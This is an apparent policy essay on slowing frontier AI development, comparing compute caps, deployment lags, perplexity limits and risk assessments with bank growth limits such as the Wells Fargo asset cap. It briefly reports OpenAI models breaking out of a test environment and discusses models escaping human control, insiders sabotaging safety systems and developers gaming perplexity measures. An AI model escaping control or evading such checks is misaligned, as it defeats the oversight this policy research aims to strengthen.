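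More detailed modeling suggests the delay would be modest. Lifland assumed, generously, that the 60 to 90 day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. On those assumptions, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. A 14-day wait throughout the same period delays the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and got 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

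In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On these estimates, the wait he proposed in November falls far short of an extra year or two, unless the agency lengthens it a great deal.

Postponing a training run may do little to delay dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial", and that the company moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Lifland's modeling puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the six weeks, and the postponed model benefits from it.

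A wait also sets aside time for testing a new model before the company relies on it. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, worked out how a legal version might operate:

- The developer files a hash of each version of the model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, so the developer can't quietly substitute another version later.
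- For the next 10 days, it may use that version only for safety testing. Lawmakers could raise the period in steps to as much as 90 days, since some faults of more capable models take longer to show up.
- The rule covers a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed level of capability are exempt.
- In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early, for example because a harmful model is already doing damage and a patched one could counter it.

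The developer may keep training a model during its wait. annawang argues that if the law blocked training as well, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would pile up unused. Such a wait wouldn't prevent every accident, because it allows testing, and the OpenAI models that broke out in July 2026 were in a test environment at the time.

The obvious adaptation for a weak developer is a longer wait. For example, every developer might wait 60 days, but one with a known fault would wait until it had fixed the fault. This would be close in spirit to the bank rule, and the developer could keep all of its computing power.

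According to elifland and romeo, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking a model's internal use to moving compute away from research. He is mostly thinking of a regime in which the decision to block is based on a risk assessment. Considering the two policies separately, elifland and romeo think compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two to get the cap's immediate slowdown and the lag's longer-term benefits. They think the two are close enough that, if one turned out to be much easier to pass, supporters should push for that one.

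Supporters of caps argue that lags would not be much simpler to enforce. Lifland points out that a developer could evade almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. To enforce a lag, an auditor would have to know which models were running on which chips and what research they were doing, so the developer would need much the same compute logs as under a cap. Supporters of caps also think a 60-day lag is too short. annawang notes that the AI Futures Project's August plan had a nine-month version. In the simple model above, a nine-month lag would stretch a doubling time of 200 days to nearly 350, close to the effect of halving the speed of research.

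Whether a lag or a cap would slow research more also depends on what has been speeding it up. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, which would favor a lag. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the share. Researchers with better AI tools come up with more ideas and need more computing to test them, so the company has a strong incentive to buy that computing too. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

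software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labor includes work done by AI. Once the extra compute counts separately, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half, and Tadepalli concludes that regulation should restrict research compute.

The formula favors neither policy by much. Progress would fall to 61% of its old rate if a cap cut research compute to a third and left labor alone, and to 55% if a lag somehow cut labor to a third and left compute alone. Tadepalli's reasoning also partly supports lags. If better AI was the reason for buying the extra chips, a rule that held back the AI would make the chips less worth buying.

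### Limits on how well a model predicts text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would limit the quality of the models themselves. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

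perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

If a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examined a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Its great advantage over a compute cap is that developers can't get around it with better algorithms. They could use a more efficient method to reach the limit with less compute, but not to go below it.

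Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, is remote from the tests anyone would base a decision on, and ignores progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily solve the comparison problem with a shared set of test text. The problem nearly disappears for a cap on a single weak developer, because a regulator could hold the developer to the perplexity of its own latest model, as the bank rule holds a bank to its size in the previous quarter. It's hard to decide when a limit should begin because perplexity is remote from practical tests and its floor is unknown, but Larsen and colleagues want to slow down now.

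Progress outside pretraining is a more serious gap. Developers improve a pretrained model with further training, including reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that this later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. That AI could probably then help build smarter ones, all without breaking the limit.

They add that a developer could cheat by making its model look worse than it is. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. A developer could also do this less blatantly. If one token in a hundred contains a Z and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 10⁻³⁰, that alone adds about 0.69 to the average of −ln p, which roughly doubles the perplexity while leaving the model just as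 useful for most purposes. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, it might not be clear what counts as cheating. A developer could have honest reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to divide text into tokens in a new way, and either change would make perplexity harder to compare.

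A perplexity limit also leaves developers free to discover better methods that they can't yet use. Thieves could take those methods, and the developer could use them to catch up quickly after the limit ended. Similarly, a compute cap can leave chips unused, and a deployment lag can leave capable models unused. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be worth having, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and would like it much more if it came with restrictions on the search for better methods. A cap on capabilities compute also restricts that kind of research.

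### Limits on assessed risk

All of these limits hold back safe models as well as dangerous ones. A regulator could instead assess how dangerous each model is. Amodei's outline would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and licensed testers would examine the model too. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a common version of this approach, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If it fails, it has to halt development until it deals with their concerns.

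A limit on risk can also be numerical. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the AI Futures Project's August plan included a monthly risk ceiling. A ceiling of 0.1% a month, for instance, would allow about a 1.2% chance of disaster over a year.

In principle, the best target for regulation is the safety of the models themselves. A developer could build models as fast and with as much compute as it liked if it could show they were safe, and would have to stop if it couldn't. Better algorithms wouldn't help it evade the limit, since a more dangerous model would fail the assessment however little compute went into it. The regulator also wouldn't need to guess how compute relates to danger.

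Westover objects that a company can be dangerous well before it has a model that is too dangerous to use. If its security is poor, thieves can steal its algorithms and build such a model themselves. A company restrained by assessments of each model might also stop too late, like a driver who plans to stop at the edge of a cliff. Westover thinks this could happen even with perfect assessments, and expects real ones to be far from perfect. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would make unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would probably carry on as before, with official approval. A rule based on vague standards is also open to favoritism, and might even delay development for too long.

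Lifland accepts that disputes over such judgments are probably unavoidable but still wants the government to have the power to block. The alternative is to trust each company to weigh risks to the public against its own profits.

A cap on weak developers is open to some of the same objections as a limit on risk, since somebody has to judge which developers are weak. That judgment may be somewhat easier, because an auditor who finds that outsiders can copy a company's models has found a fault without needing a theory of how to prove a model safe. But judging whether a developer's alignment or testing is poor depends on the same immature science as a limit on risk.

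### Supervision without a cap

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a way to supervise a developer without committing to any of these limits. American law often regulates whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would do the same for the five to ten American firms at the AI frontier. A firm might come under the law once its annual spending on AI research passed a certain amount. Supervisors would then look at things that a law covering only particular models can miss, such as how the firm handles its algorithmic secrets or watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems.

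Their main evidence against using training compute to decide which models to regulate is a pair of OpenAI models from September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. It does better with more time to reason, so a large part of the relevant compute is used after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. This is a problem for the rule drafted earlier, which covers developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Annual research spending would probably be a better test of who is covered.

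A cap on a covered developer could still be useful, because a total for capabilities compute also includes the experiments and training that go into small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse a cap, though. They say that requirements of any stringency could fit their framework, and they take no position on which to adopt. They argue for something like the bank supervisor, and a legislature could accept their whole argument without adopting the growth limit.

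### The case against slowing one developer

A compute cap on one developer leaves its rivals free to carry on. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic would probably lose its lead in less than a month if it paused to work on safety. CA23 is criticizing a voluntary plan to race ahead and then pause, but the same problem applies to a compulsory freeze. The bank timetable allows three and a half months just to submit and approve a recovery plan, so a developer with a one-month lead would lose it before the regulator approved its plan.

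A developer that overtakes a capped one might be no safer. Amodei wrote in September that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If the regulator's tests are crude, it may cap the company with the most visible accident and let one with the same fault but better luck move ahead. However, developers can also lose time without a cap. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. A developer that fixed its faults early might therefore lose less ground than a comparison of compute alone would suggest.

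The same worry applies to China if the frozen developer holds America's lead. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Parrack thinks the United States could slow all its developers and stay ahead, because its main advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could give up some of its lead to improve safety, then match China's pace with only part of its compute. This might not work if export controls on chips fail, or if China pools its compute and American companies can't. Westover notes that much Chinese progress follows American work, so the true lead is larger than it looks. Lifland doubts that any lead is long enough, because he thinks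 making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement. Freezing one company would set the United States back less than slowing all of them, provided another American company was close behind.

Restraints can help whoever is already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that everything in Amodei's September plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race when he wrote it. Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Similarly, Leicht mentions that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested that Meta might move computing from research to serving customers. Cynics might note that Meta has been better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Companies can be expected to prefer the restraint that hurts them least. If a cap falls on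 a challenger, the leaders lose a competitor, which greatly reduces competition in an industry of five to ten firms.

Karpf, though, objects to the industry designing regulation, not to regulation itself. Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside each company, on the model of bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens heavy fines. He doubts that evaluators could stay independent if the companies funded their salaries, and he expects that if they earned far less than the staff around them, they would soon apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited until Enron collapsed in scandal. These objections count against voluntary restraint and, if anything, favor a cap imposed by law.

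Giving that power to a government creates a different danger, because officials could abuse it. A bank regulator has to point to a capital ratio, but an AI regulator would often rely on its own opinion of a company's safety work, and a company it penalized could lose its place in the market. An official might be able to get a favor just by mentioning a possible penalty. Amodei would guard against this with a well-defined administrative process. But a hearing and an appeal take time, and a developer that is frozen while it appeals may lose its lead even if it wins. If the freeze starts only after the appeal, a dangerous developer keeps growing until then. The bank rule mostly avoids this dilemma because there is rarely much to dispute about a capital ratio.

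A penalty for faults also gives a company a reason not to look for them. Westover argues that, under limits on assessed risk, a company that might have to stop will be less keen to run tests in which its models could misbehave. A compute cap has the same drawback, which a regulator could reduce by penalizing developers less for faults they report themselves than for faults that others find.

Some opponents of new rules would leave safety to the courts, where people harmed by an AI system can sue. Amodei wants to keep this liability in full but doesn't think it is enough. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because companies' incentives differ from the public's. If a developer's models could do more damage than the company is worth, its owners can leave the worst losses to others, as the owners of a failing thrift can.

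Slower development also makes people wait longer for any benefits. Amodei, who supports slowing down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a great many people would die because of a year's delay. But this objection and the one about rivals can't both apply in full to a cap on one developer, because rivals that quickly overtook it would supply most of the benefits at about the same time.

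Gan's economic model suggests that a regulator might get much of the safety without the delay. In the model, an AI lab divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, within limits on how much service customers lose and how late any capability arrives. If extra computing for safety comes from customers, new capabilities still arrive on their original dates. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new capability, but the world also spends longer at each level of danger, and customers wait longer for better models.

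Taking computing from customers, with most of it going to safety early on, works nearly as well as the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 51%; if it has a 25% chance, this lowers it to 14%. In both cases the rule that also cuts research does less than one percentage point better. So if a developer's fault is doing too little safety research, ordering it to do more might be nearly as good as capping everything else. The result depends on safety computing reliably improving safety. A developer with careless managers or poor security might get very little from the extra chips, and its customers would still lose the service.

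Leicht argues that people who want no restraint may end up with a worse one. Leicht expects fast progress or further accidents to frighten politicians eventually. If nobody has worked out a careful way to slow down by then, politicians will use a crude one, such as shutting down a lab or two or banning new models. Leicht thinks even a technology enthusiast could want a mild speed limit now, because the alternative might be a crackdown that takes AI out of private hands.

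## Whether growth limits have worked on banks

American regulators limit bank growth through prompt corrective action and through asset caps written for individual banks, and people often confuse the two. Prompt corrective action has applied to hundreds of banks, but the effect of its growth limit can't be separated from that of the other restrictions. The effect of a growth limit is much easier to see under an asset cap, but nearly all the evidence comes from one bank, Wells Fargo.

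### Prompt corrective action in the financial crisis

According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review that Congress ordered after the financial crisis, the number of bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. This made the law look successful, but the economy was strong and most banks were healthy, so hardly anything tested the rules until 2008.

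GAO looked at every bank that fell into the undercapitalized category or a lower one between January 2006 and September 2010. There were 569. By the end of that period they had fared as follows:

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 270 | 47% |
| Open, but still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 | 39% |
| Dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 | 8% |
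| Open, and neither undercapitalized nor on the list | 30 | 5% |

Only about one in twenty of the 569 undercapitalized banks had clearly recovered by September 2010. Judging the law by that figure is a little unfair, because GAO took its count while the banking crisis was still under way. By GAO's quarterly counts, about 70% of these banks first became undercapitalized in 2009 or 2010, and some of those still struggling in September 2010 presumably recovered later. But nearly half of the 569 had already failed.

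The law's main aim, though, was to get weak banks repaired or closed before their losses reached the insurance fund, and here the results were worse. All 270 failures cost the fund money, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first becoming undercapitalized, and their median loss was 29.1%. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition before they failed, those that had gone through prompt corrective action lost 1 to 3 percentage points less, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, GAO could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

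The inspectors general of the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Treasury jointly reviewed the same period. They concluded that regulators had applied the rules appropriately, but that the rules were less effective because they relied on capital and because the downturn was sudden and severe (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

A bank's capital falls late, because it drops only when the bank recognizes losses on loans that have already gone bad. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Regulators had usually known about the trouble for much longer. GAO found that 82.5% of 252 banks that failed from 2008 on had been on a regulator's watch list within the two years before they failed. For those banks, the median time from entering the list to failing was 631 days, or about seven quarters.

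A rough calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose a bank would otherwise grow by a fraction g each quarter, and that every dollar of its assets loses the same share of its value when the bank fails. A freeze that begins n quarters before the failure then reduces the insurance fund's loss by

1 − (1 + g)^(−n).

If a reckless bank is growing by 8% a quarter, freezing its growth two quarters before it fails reduces the loss by 14%, and freezing it seven quarters before reduces the loss by 42%. If the bank is growing by 2% a quarter, the reductions are only 4% and 13%. So even a growth limit that works perfectly can't save much if it begins two quarters before the bank fails, though all these savings would be larger if a desperate bank's newest loans were also its worst, as they often were at the thrifts.

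### Separating the growth limit from the rest

The same calculation shows a gap in GAO's comparison, which measured losses as a percentage of assets. If a freeze stops a bank from adding loans as bad as its old ones, its loss is smaller in dollars but the same as a percentage of assets. The growth limit could therefore have saved the insurance fund a good deal of money without changing GAO's percentages.

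GAO assessed the restrictions as a package. Isolating the growth limit's effect would be hard because the automatic restrictions all begin on the same day, so no bank gets the growth limit without the others. Checking whether undercapitalized banks stopped growing would also show little, because in 2009 many of them were writing off bad loans and couldn't raise new capital, and would probably have shrunk without any rule. Comparing banks just above the threshold with banks just below it would be a better test, but it would still measure the whole package, and the two groups would differ from the start because banks near the threshold try hard to stay above it.

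The law's biggest benefit may be that banks try to stay above the threshold. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid triggering the restrictions. A study of only the banks that fell below the threshold would not capture this effect. Officials also valued the 90-day deadline for closing the worst banks because it gives potential buyers time to examine a bank, which leads them to bid more. But some people GAO interviewed thought the rules scare off investors, who expect to lose everything if the regulator closes the bank. That would make the rules partly self-defeating, since new investment is one of the few ways to rebuild a bank's capital quickly.

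Some older evidence favors firm action in general. In 1991, before the law took effect, GAO found that banks short of capital were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available, and that banks treated more mildly did not improve. It thought regulators could and should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases it studied. The link between strong measures and improvement is only a correlation, because regulators chose which banks to be tough with. It is stronger evidence for toughness if they saved their strongest measures for the banks in the worst shape, and weaker if they saved them for the banks most likely to cooperate.

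GAO also noticed that regulators had focused on the missing capital rather than the bad loans, weak earnings or poor management that had used it up. When the Federal Reserve imposed the first asset cap, it focused on the underlying problems instead.

### The order against Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's problem was misconduct and weak compliance, not a lack of capital. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* recounts that employees had opened millions of credit cards and checking accounts in customers' names without their knowledge, and that further abuses surfaced in the car-loan and mortgage businesses. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) traces the weak compliance to a strategy that emphasized sales and growth without risk management to match. The company had also not fully corrected faults that supervisors had already pointed out.

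The order capped the company's total assets, averaged over the current quarter and the one before it, at their level on December 31, 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The company could therefore hold $1.98 trillion in one quarter if it had held $1.92 trillion in the previous one. Unlike the limit under prompt corrective action, the cap did not fall if the company shrank.

To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to:

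1. submit plans within 60 days for better oversight by its board and better management of compliance and operational risk;
2. get the Federal Reserve to accept them;
3. carry them out, and complete an independent review of the results to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction;
4. receive written notice that it had met all of these conditions.

None of this involved a number like a capital ratio. Supervisors had to judge whether a very large company was now well run.

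Under the cap, Wells Fargo could continue to accept deposits and make loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). The company would also replace four of its directors within the year, and the Federal Reserve made every current director sign the order. By consenting, Wells Fargo gave up its rights to a hearing and to challenge the order in court, so the Federal Reserve did not have to decide whether to freeze the company's growth during an appeal.

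Under the order's terms, the cap could have been short, since the first independent review was due by September 30, 2018, less than eight months away. But early in 2019 the bank expected to stay under the cap for the whole of that year, according to the Risk.net article *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*. The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* took effect on May 30, 2025, more than seven years after the cap began. The rest of the 2018 order ended in March 2026, after a second independent review. The Federal Reserve (2026) wrote that the repair work had by then "spanned nearly a decade".

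The Federal Reserve relaxed the cap once, in April 2020, when it let Wells Fargo exceed the limit to make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. For one of the lending programs, the Federal Reserve required the bank to give an agreed part of its earnings on the extra loans to the Treasury or to a nonprofit that supports small businesses. The bank made the loans, and the requirement gave it less reason to treat the exception as a way around its punishment.

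### What the cap cost Wells Fargo

The cap held. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, another Risk.net analysis, found that Wells Fargo's assets barely grew between the end of 2017 and early 2025, while those of other large American banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%, or roughly 2% to 13% a year. JPMorgan Chase added nearly $2 trillion in assets and Bank of America about $1 trillion, according to Capital Brief's *Wells Fargo shares rise as US Fed lifts growth cap*.

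Some of that gap would have opened without the cap, because the scandals had damaged the bank's reputation and at times it had little use for more room to grow. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* quotes chief executive Charlie Scharf, more than five years into the cap, as saying it was "not a material limitation" at the time because of weak loan demand and the trend in deposits. He said the cap had been a material limitation before and would be again.

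The asset cap hurt Wells Fargo most in 2020. When interest rates fall, a bank earns less on each dollar it lends, but it can make up some of the difference by lending more. The cap prevented Wells Fargo from doing this. Its net interest income, which is what it earns on loans and securities minus what it pays for deposits and other funding, fell by 18% in the second quarter of that year. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* reports the finance chief's estimate that the damage might have been half as bad without the cap.

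Wells Fargo's asset cap sent business elsewhere. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia who co-wrote a paper on the cap, estimates that the bank lost deposits equal to 2.2% of aggregate bank deposits, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *What’s next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*. The bank turned some of those deposits away itself, pushing out $15 billion from other financial institutions in the first quarter under the cap, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*.

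The best evidence that the cap was still restraining Wells Fargo in 2025 is the bank's faster growth after it ended. Wells Fargo's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Supplement* shows average assets rising by less than 1% between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, from $1,919 billion to $1,933 billion. They then rose by almost 8% over the next two quarters, to $2,080 billion. Wells Fargo (2026) put its assets at about $2.3 trillion in the middle of 2026, some 18% above the old ceiling.

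Lending took longer to respond. *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion* describes an early expansion in which securities and trading assets were prominent. That fits the view of Keith Horowitz, a Citigroup analyst quoted in National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo*, that economic uncertainty and weak demand had held back new business in early 2025 more than the cap had. But average loans in the second quarter of 2026 were 12% higher than a year earlier, according to Wells Fargo (2026). Over the same year, the company's common equity tier 1 ratio fell from 11.1% to 10.3%. The order had never been about capital, and the ratio is still far above the 6.5% that a well-capitalized bank needs.

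### What Wells Fargo did inside the limit

A cap on total assets treats a dollar of cash and a dollar of risky lending the same. This gives the bank a reason to get rid of its safest assets, because they usually earn the least. Suppose a bank has 20 in cash earning 2% and 80 in loans earning 5%, for a yearly income of 4.4. Under a cap of 100, it can still raise its income to 4.7 by swapping 10 of the cash for loans. Its total assets haven't changed, so it has obeyed the cap, but it now has more loans that can go bad and less cash to meet withdrawals.

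Regulators can look for this by dividing a bank's risk-weighted assets by its total assets, a ratio known as risk density. If cash has a weight of zero and these loans count in full, the bank's risk density rises from 80% to 90%.

Wells Fargo seems to have shifted slightly toward riskier assets in its first year under the cap. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* reports that its risk density (risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets) rose from 64.6% to 65.8% during 2018, in contrast to other large American banks. Its total assets fell by $56 billion, or 3%, that year. On those figures, its risk-weighted assets fell by only about 1%, so it shed mostly low-risk assets. However, *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo* reports that risk-weighted assets also fell by 3%, which would leave the density about the same. The reports may differ because large American banks calculate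 risk-weighted assets in two ways, but a rise that depends on the method is weak evidence of a shift toward riskier assets.

Later evidence suggests there was no lasting shift toward risk. In the two years to the end of 2019, the bank's cash fell by 34%, as the theory predicts, according to *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo*. But the bank also expanded its reverse repo business, which makes short-term loans backed by securities. Such loans are usually safe, so part of the change replaced one low-risk asset with another that paid a bit more. Over the full seven years, Risk.net found that Wells Fargo's risk density lagged behind that of its rivals.

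The bank shed assets that earned little, but there is little sign that this made it riskier. Supervisors were watching it unusually closely, and it was trying to persuade them that it could manage risk. A capped bank under less scrutiny might have behaved differently. A capped developer would have a similar reason to drop its least productive experiments and use more efficient algorithms.

Marinac, whom InsuranceNewsNet also interviewed, agreed that the cap had held Wells Fargo back, but thought that having to find creative ways to make money would help the bank later.

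### Whether the cap fixed the bank

The Federal Reserve thinks Wells Fargo improved. It based its decision to lift the cap on its own examination of the company's governance and on outside assessments (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had until recently led supervision, credited management, the board and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

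It is harder to say how much of this was due to the cap. Wells Fargo also got new directors and a new chief executive, and it was under orders from two other regulators. No similar bank had the same faults and the same order without a cap, so there is nothing to compare it with. The cap clearly gave shareholders a reason to want the problems fixed, a reason that grew stronger each year as rivals pulled ahead. But the work took more than seven years, so either it was enormous or the pressure was weaker than it looks from outside.

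The other prominent case is TD, a Canadian bank that pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges arising from failures to stop money laundering. Like Wells Fargo, TD had broken rules and was not short of capital. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, capped the assets of TD's two American banks at about $434 billion, their combined size at the end of September. Unlike Wells Fargo's order, TD's said the regulator could make the banks shrink by up to 7% if they missed their deadlines for fixing the faults. Setting a penalty for delay in advance seems a sensible response to the Wells Fargo experience.

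### What carries over to an AI developer

The Wells Fargo order is a closer model for a compute cap than prompt corrective action is. The Federal Reserve found that the company had grown faster than its ability to manage the risks, and stopped its growth until that ability caught up. The complaint against a weak developer is almost exactly the same. The case also shows that a regulator can limit growth without a measure like a capital ratio and without disrupting service to existing customers.

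Wells Fargo's consent probably helped. A bank needs its regulators' permission for many things, so it has good reason not to fight them. An AI developer that expected to lose its lead within months would be more tempted to go to court, and a regulator with few other powers over it would have less to bargain with.

The length of Wells Fargo's cap is a poor guide to how long a cap on an AI developer should last. If developers quadruple their training compute each year, a rival would grow by 18.5% in about six weeks, which took the slowest-growing of Wells Fargo's peers seven years, and by the fastest peer's 141.8% in less than eight months. A regulator that took even one year to decide whether a developer's governance was good enough would have imposed a much harsher penalty than Wells Fargo faced.

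The cap on Wells Fargo was so rigid partly because it was all or nothing. The bank could fix nine faults out of ten and still have no more room to grow. Prompt corrective action, by contrast, can let a recovering bank grow a little. A compute cap could start from a finding about governance, as the Wells Fargo order did, and then allow some growth each time the developer passed an independent review of one of its faults. As with the pandemic exception, the regulator could also allow extra training compute for something urgent, such as a model that patches a dangerous flaw, on condition that the developer gave up the profit.

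## What would show that a developer is weak

The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth because it judged the company badly run. Prompt corrective action doesn't require such a judgment, because a bank's quarterly report shows whether its capital ratio is too low. A regulator that wanted to cap a weak AI developer's training compute would have to find a substitute for that ratio or do without one.

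### Why AI has no capital ratio

Freezing a profitable bank's total assets automatically raises its capital ratio, even if the bank gets no better at lending. The regulator can also use that ratio to decide when to start and end the freeze.

No known measure of an AI developer's safety improves just because its training compute is frozen. If a model's filters catch 90% of attempts to misuse it on the day a freeze begins, they will still catch about 90% a year later unless somebody improves them. The model will also be just as easy for a thief to copy unless somebody improves its security.

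Anthropic, for example, did not run its filters against biological weapons on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Freezing Anthropic's compute would not have turned the filters on.

A regulator could try to define a safety margin as the strength of a developer's safeguards minus the danger of its models. A freeze would widen the margin if it held back the danger while the safety work continued. That is plausible, and it is the main argument for a cap, but it depends on the developer using the time well. The regulator also can't calculate the margin, because nobody has a common unit for safeguards and danger. It therefore has to look for a direct signal of weakness that two honest inspectors would agree on, that arrives early enough to act on, and that a developer can't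 easily game.

### Broken promises and crossed thresholds

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies on what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a breach is already illegal there. A breach looks like an ideal trigger for a cap, since the company chose the standard.

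But a company is less likely to breach a framework that promises little. Only eight of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting the development of a model. xAI's relied on numerical tests more than most, which should make breaches easy to spot, but it was one of the four without a halting condition. Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. All twelve companies expected to revise their frameworks, and if a breach led to a compute cap, they would have good reason to replace precise promises with vague ones.

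Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply, as Anthropic found in 2026. Its policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out. Anthropic crosses it when two things are true:

1. The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
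2. Automated research is a plausible explanation.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "about two" would have been more informative than "below two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier, the company had published its view that its newest model did not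 meet the threshold.

A bank with a leverage ratio of 3.97% is clearly undercapitalized, but a developer can dispute a speed-up of 1.97 for months because estimates of speed-up are uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

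The threshold also covers progress that the company expects, so it can give an earlier warning than a capital ratio, which falls only after loans have gone bad. However, outsiders can't easily check those expectations, and crossing the threshold doesn't show that a developer is weak. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

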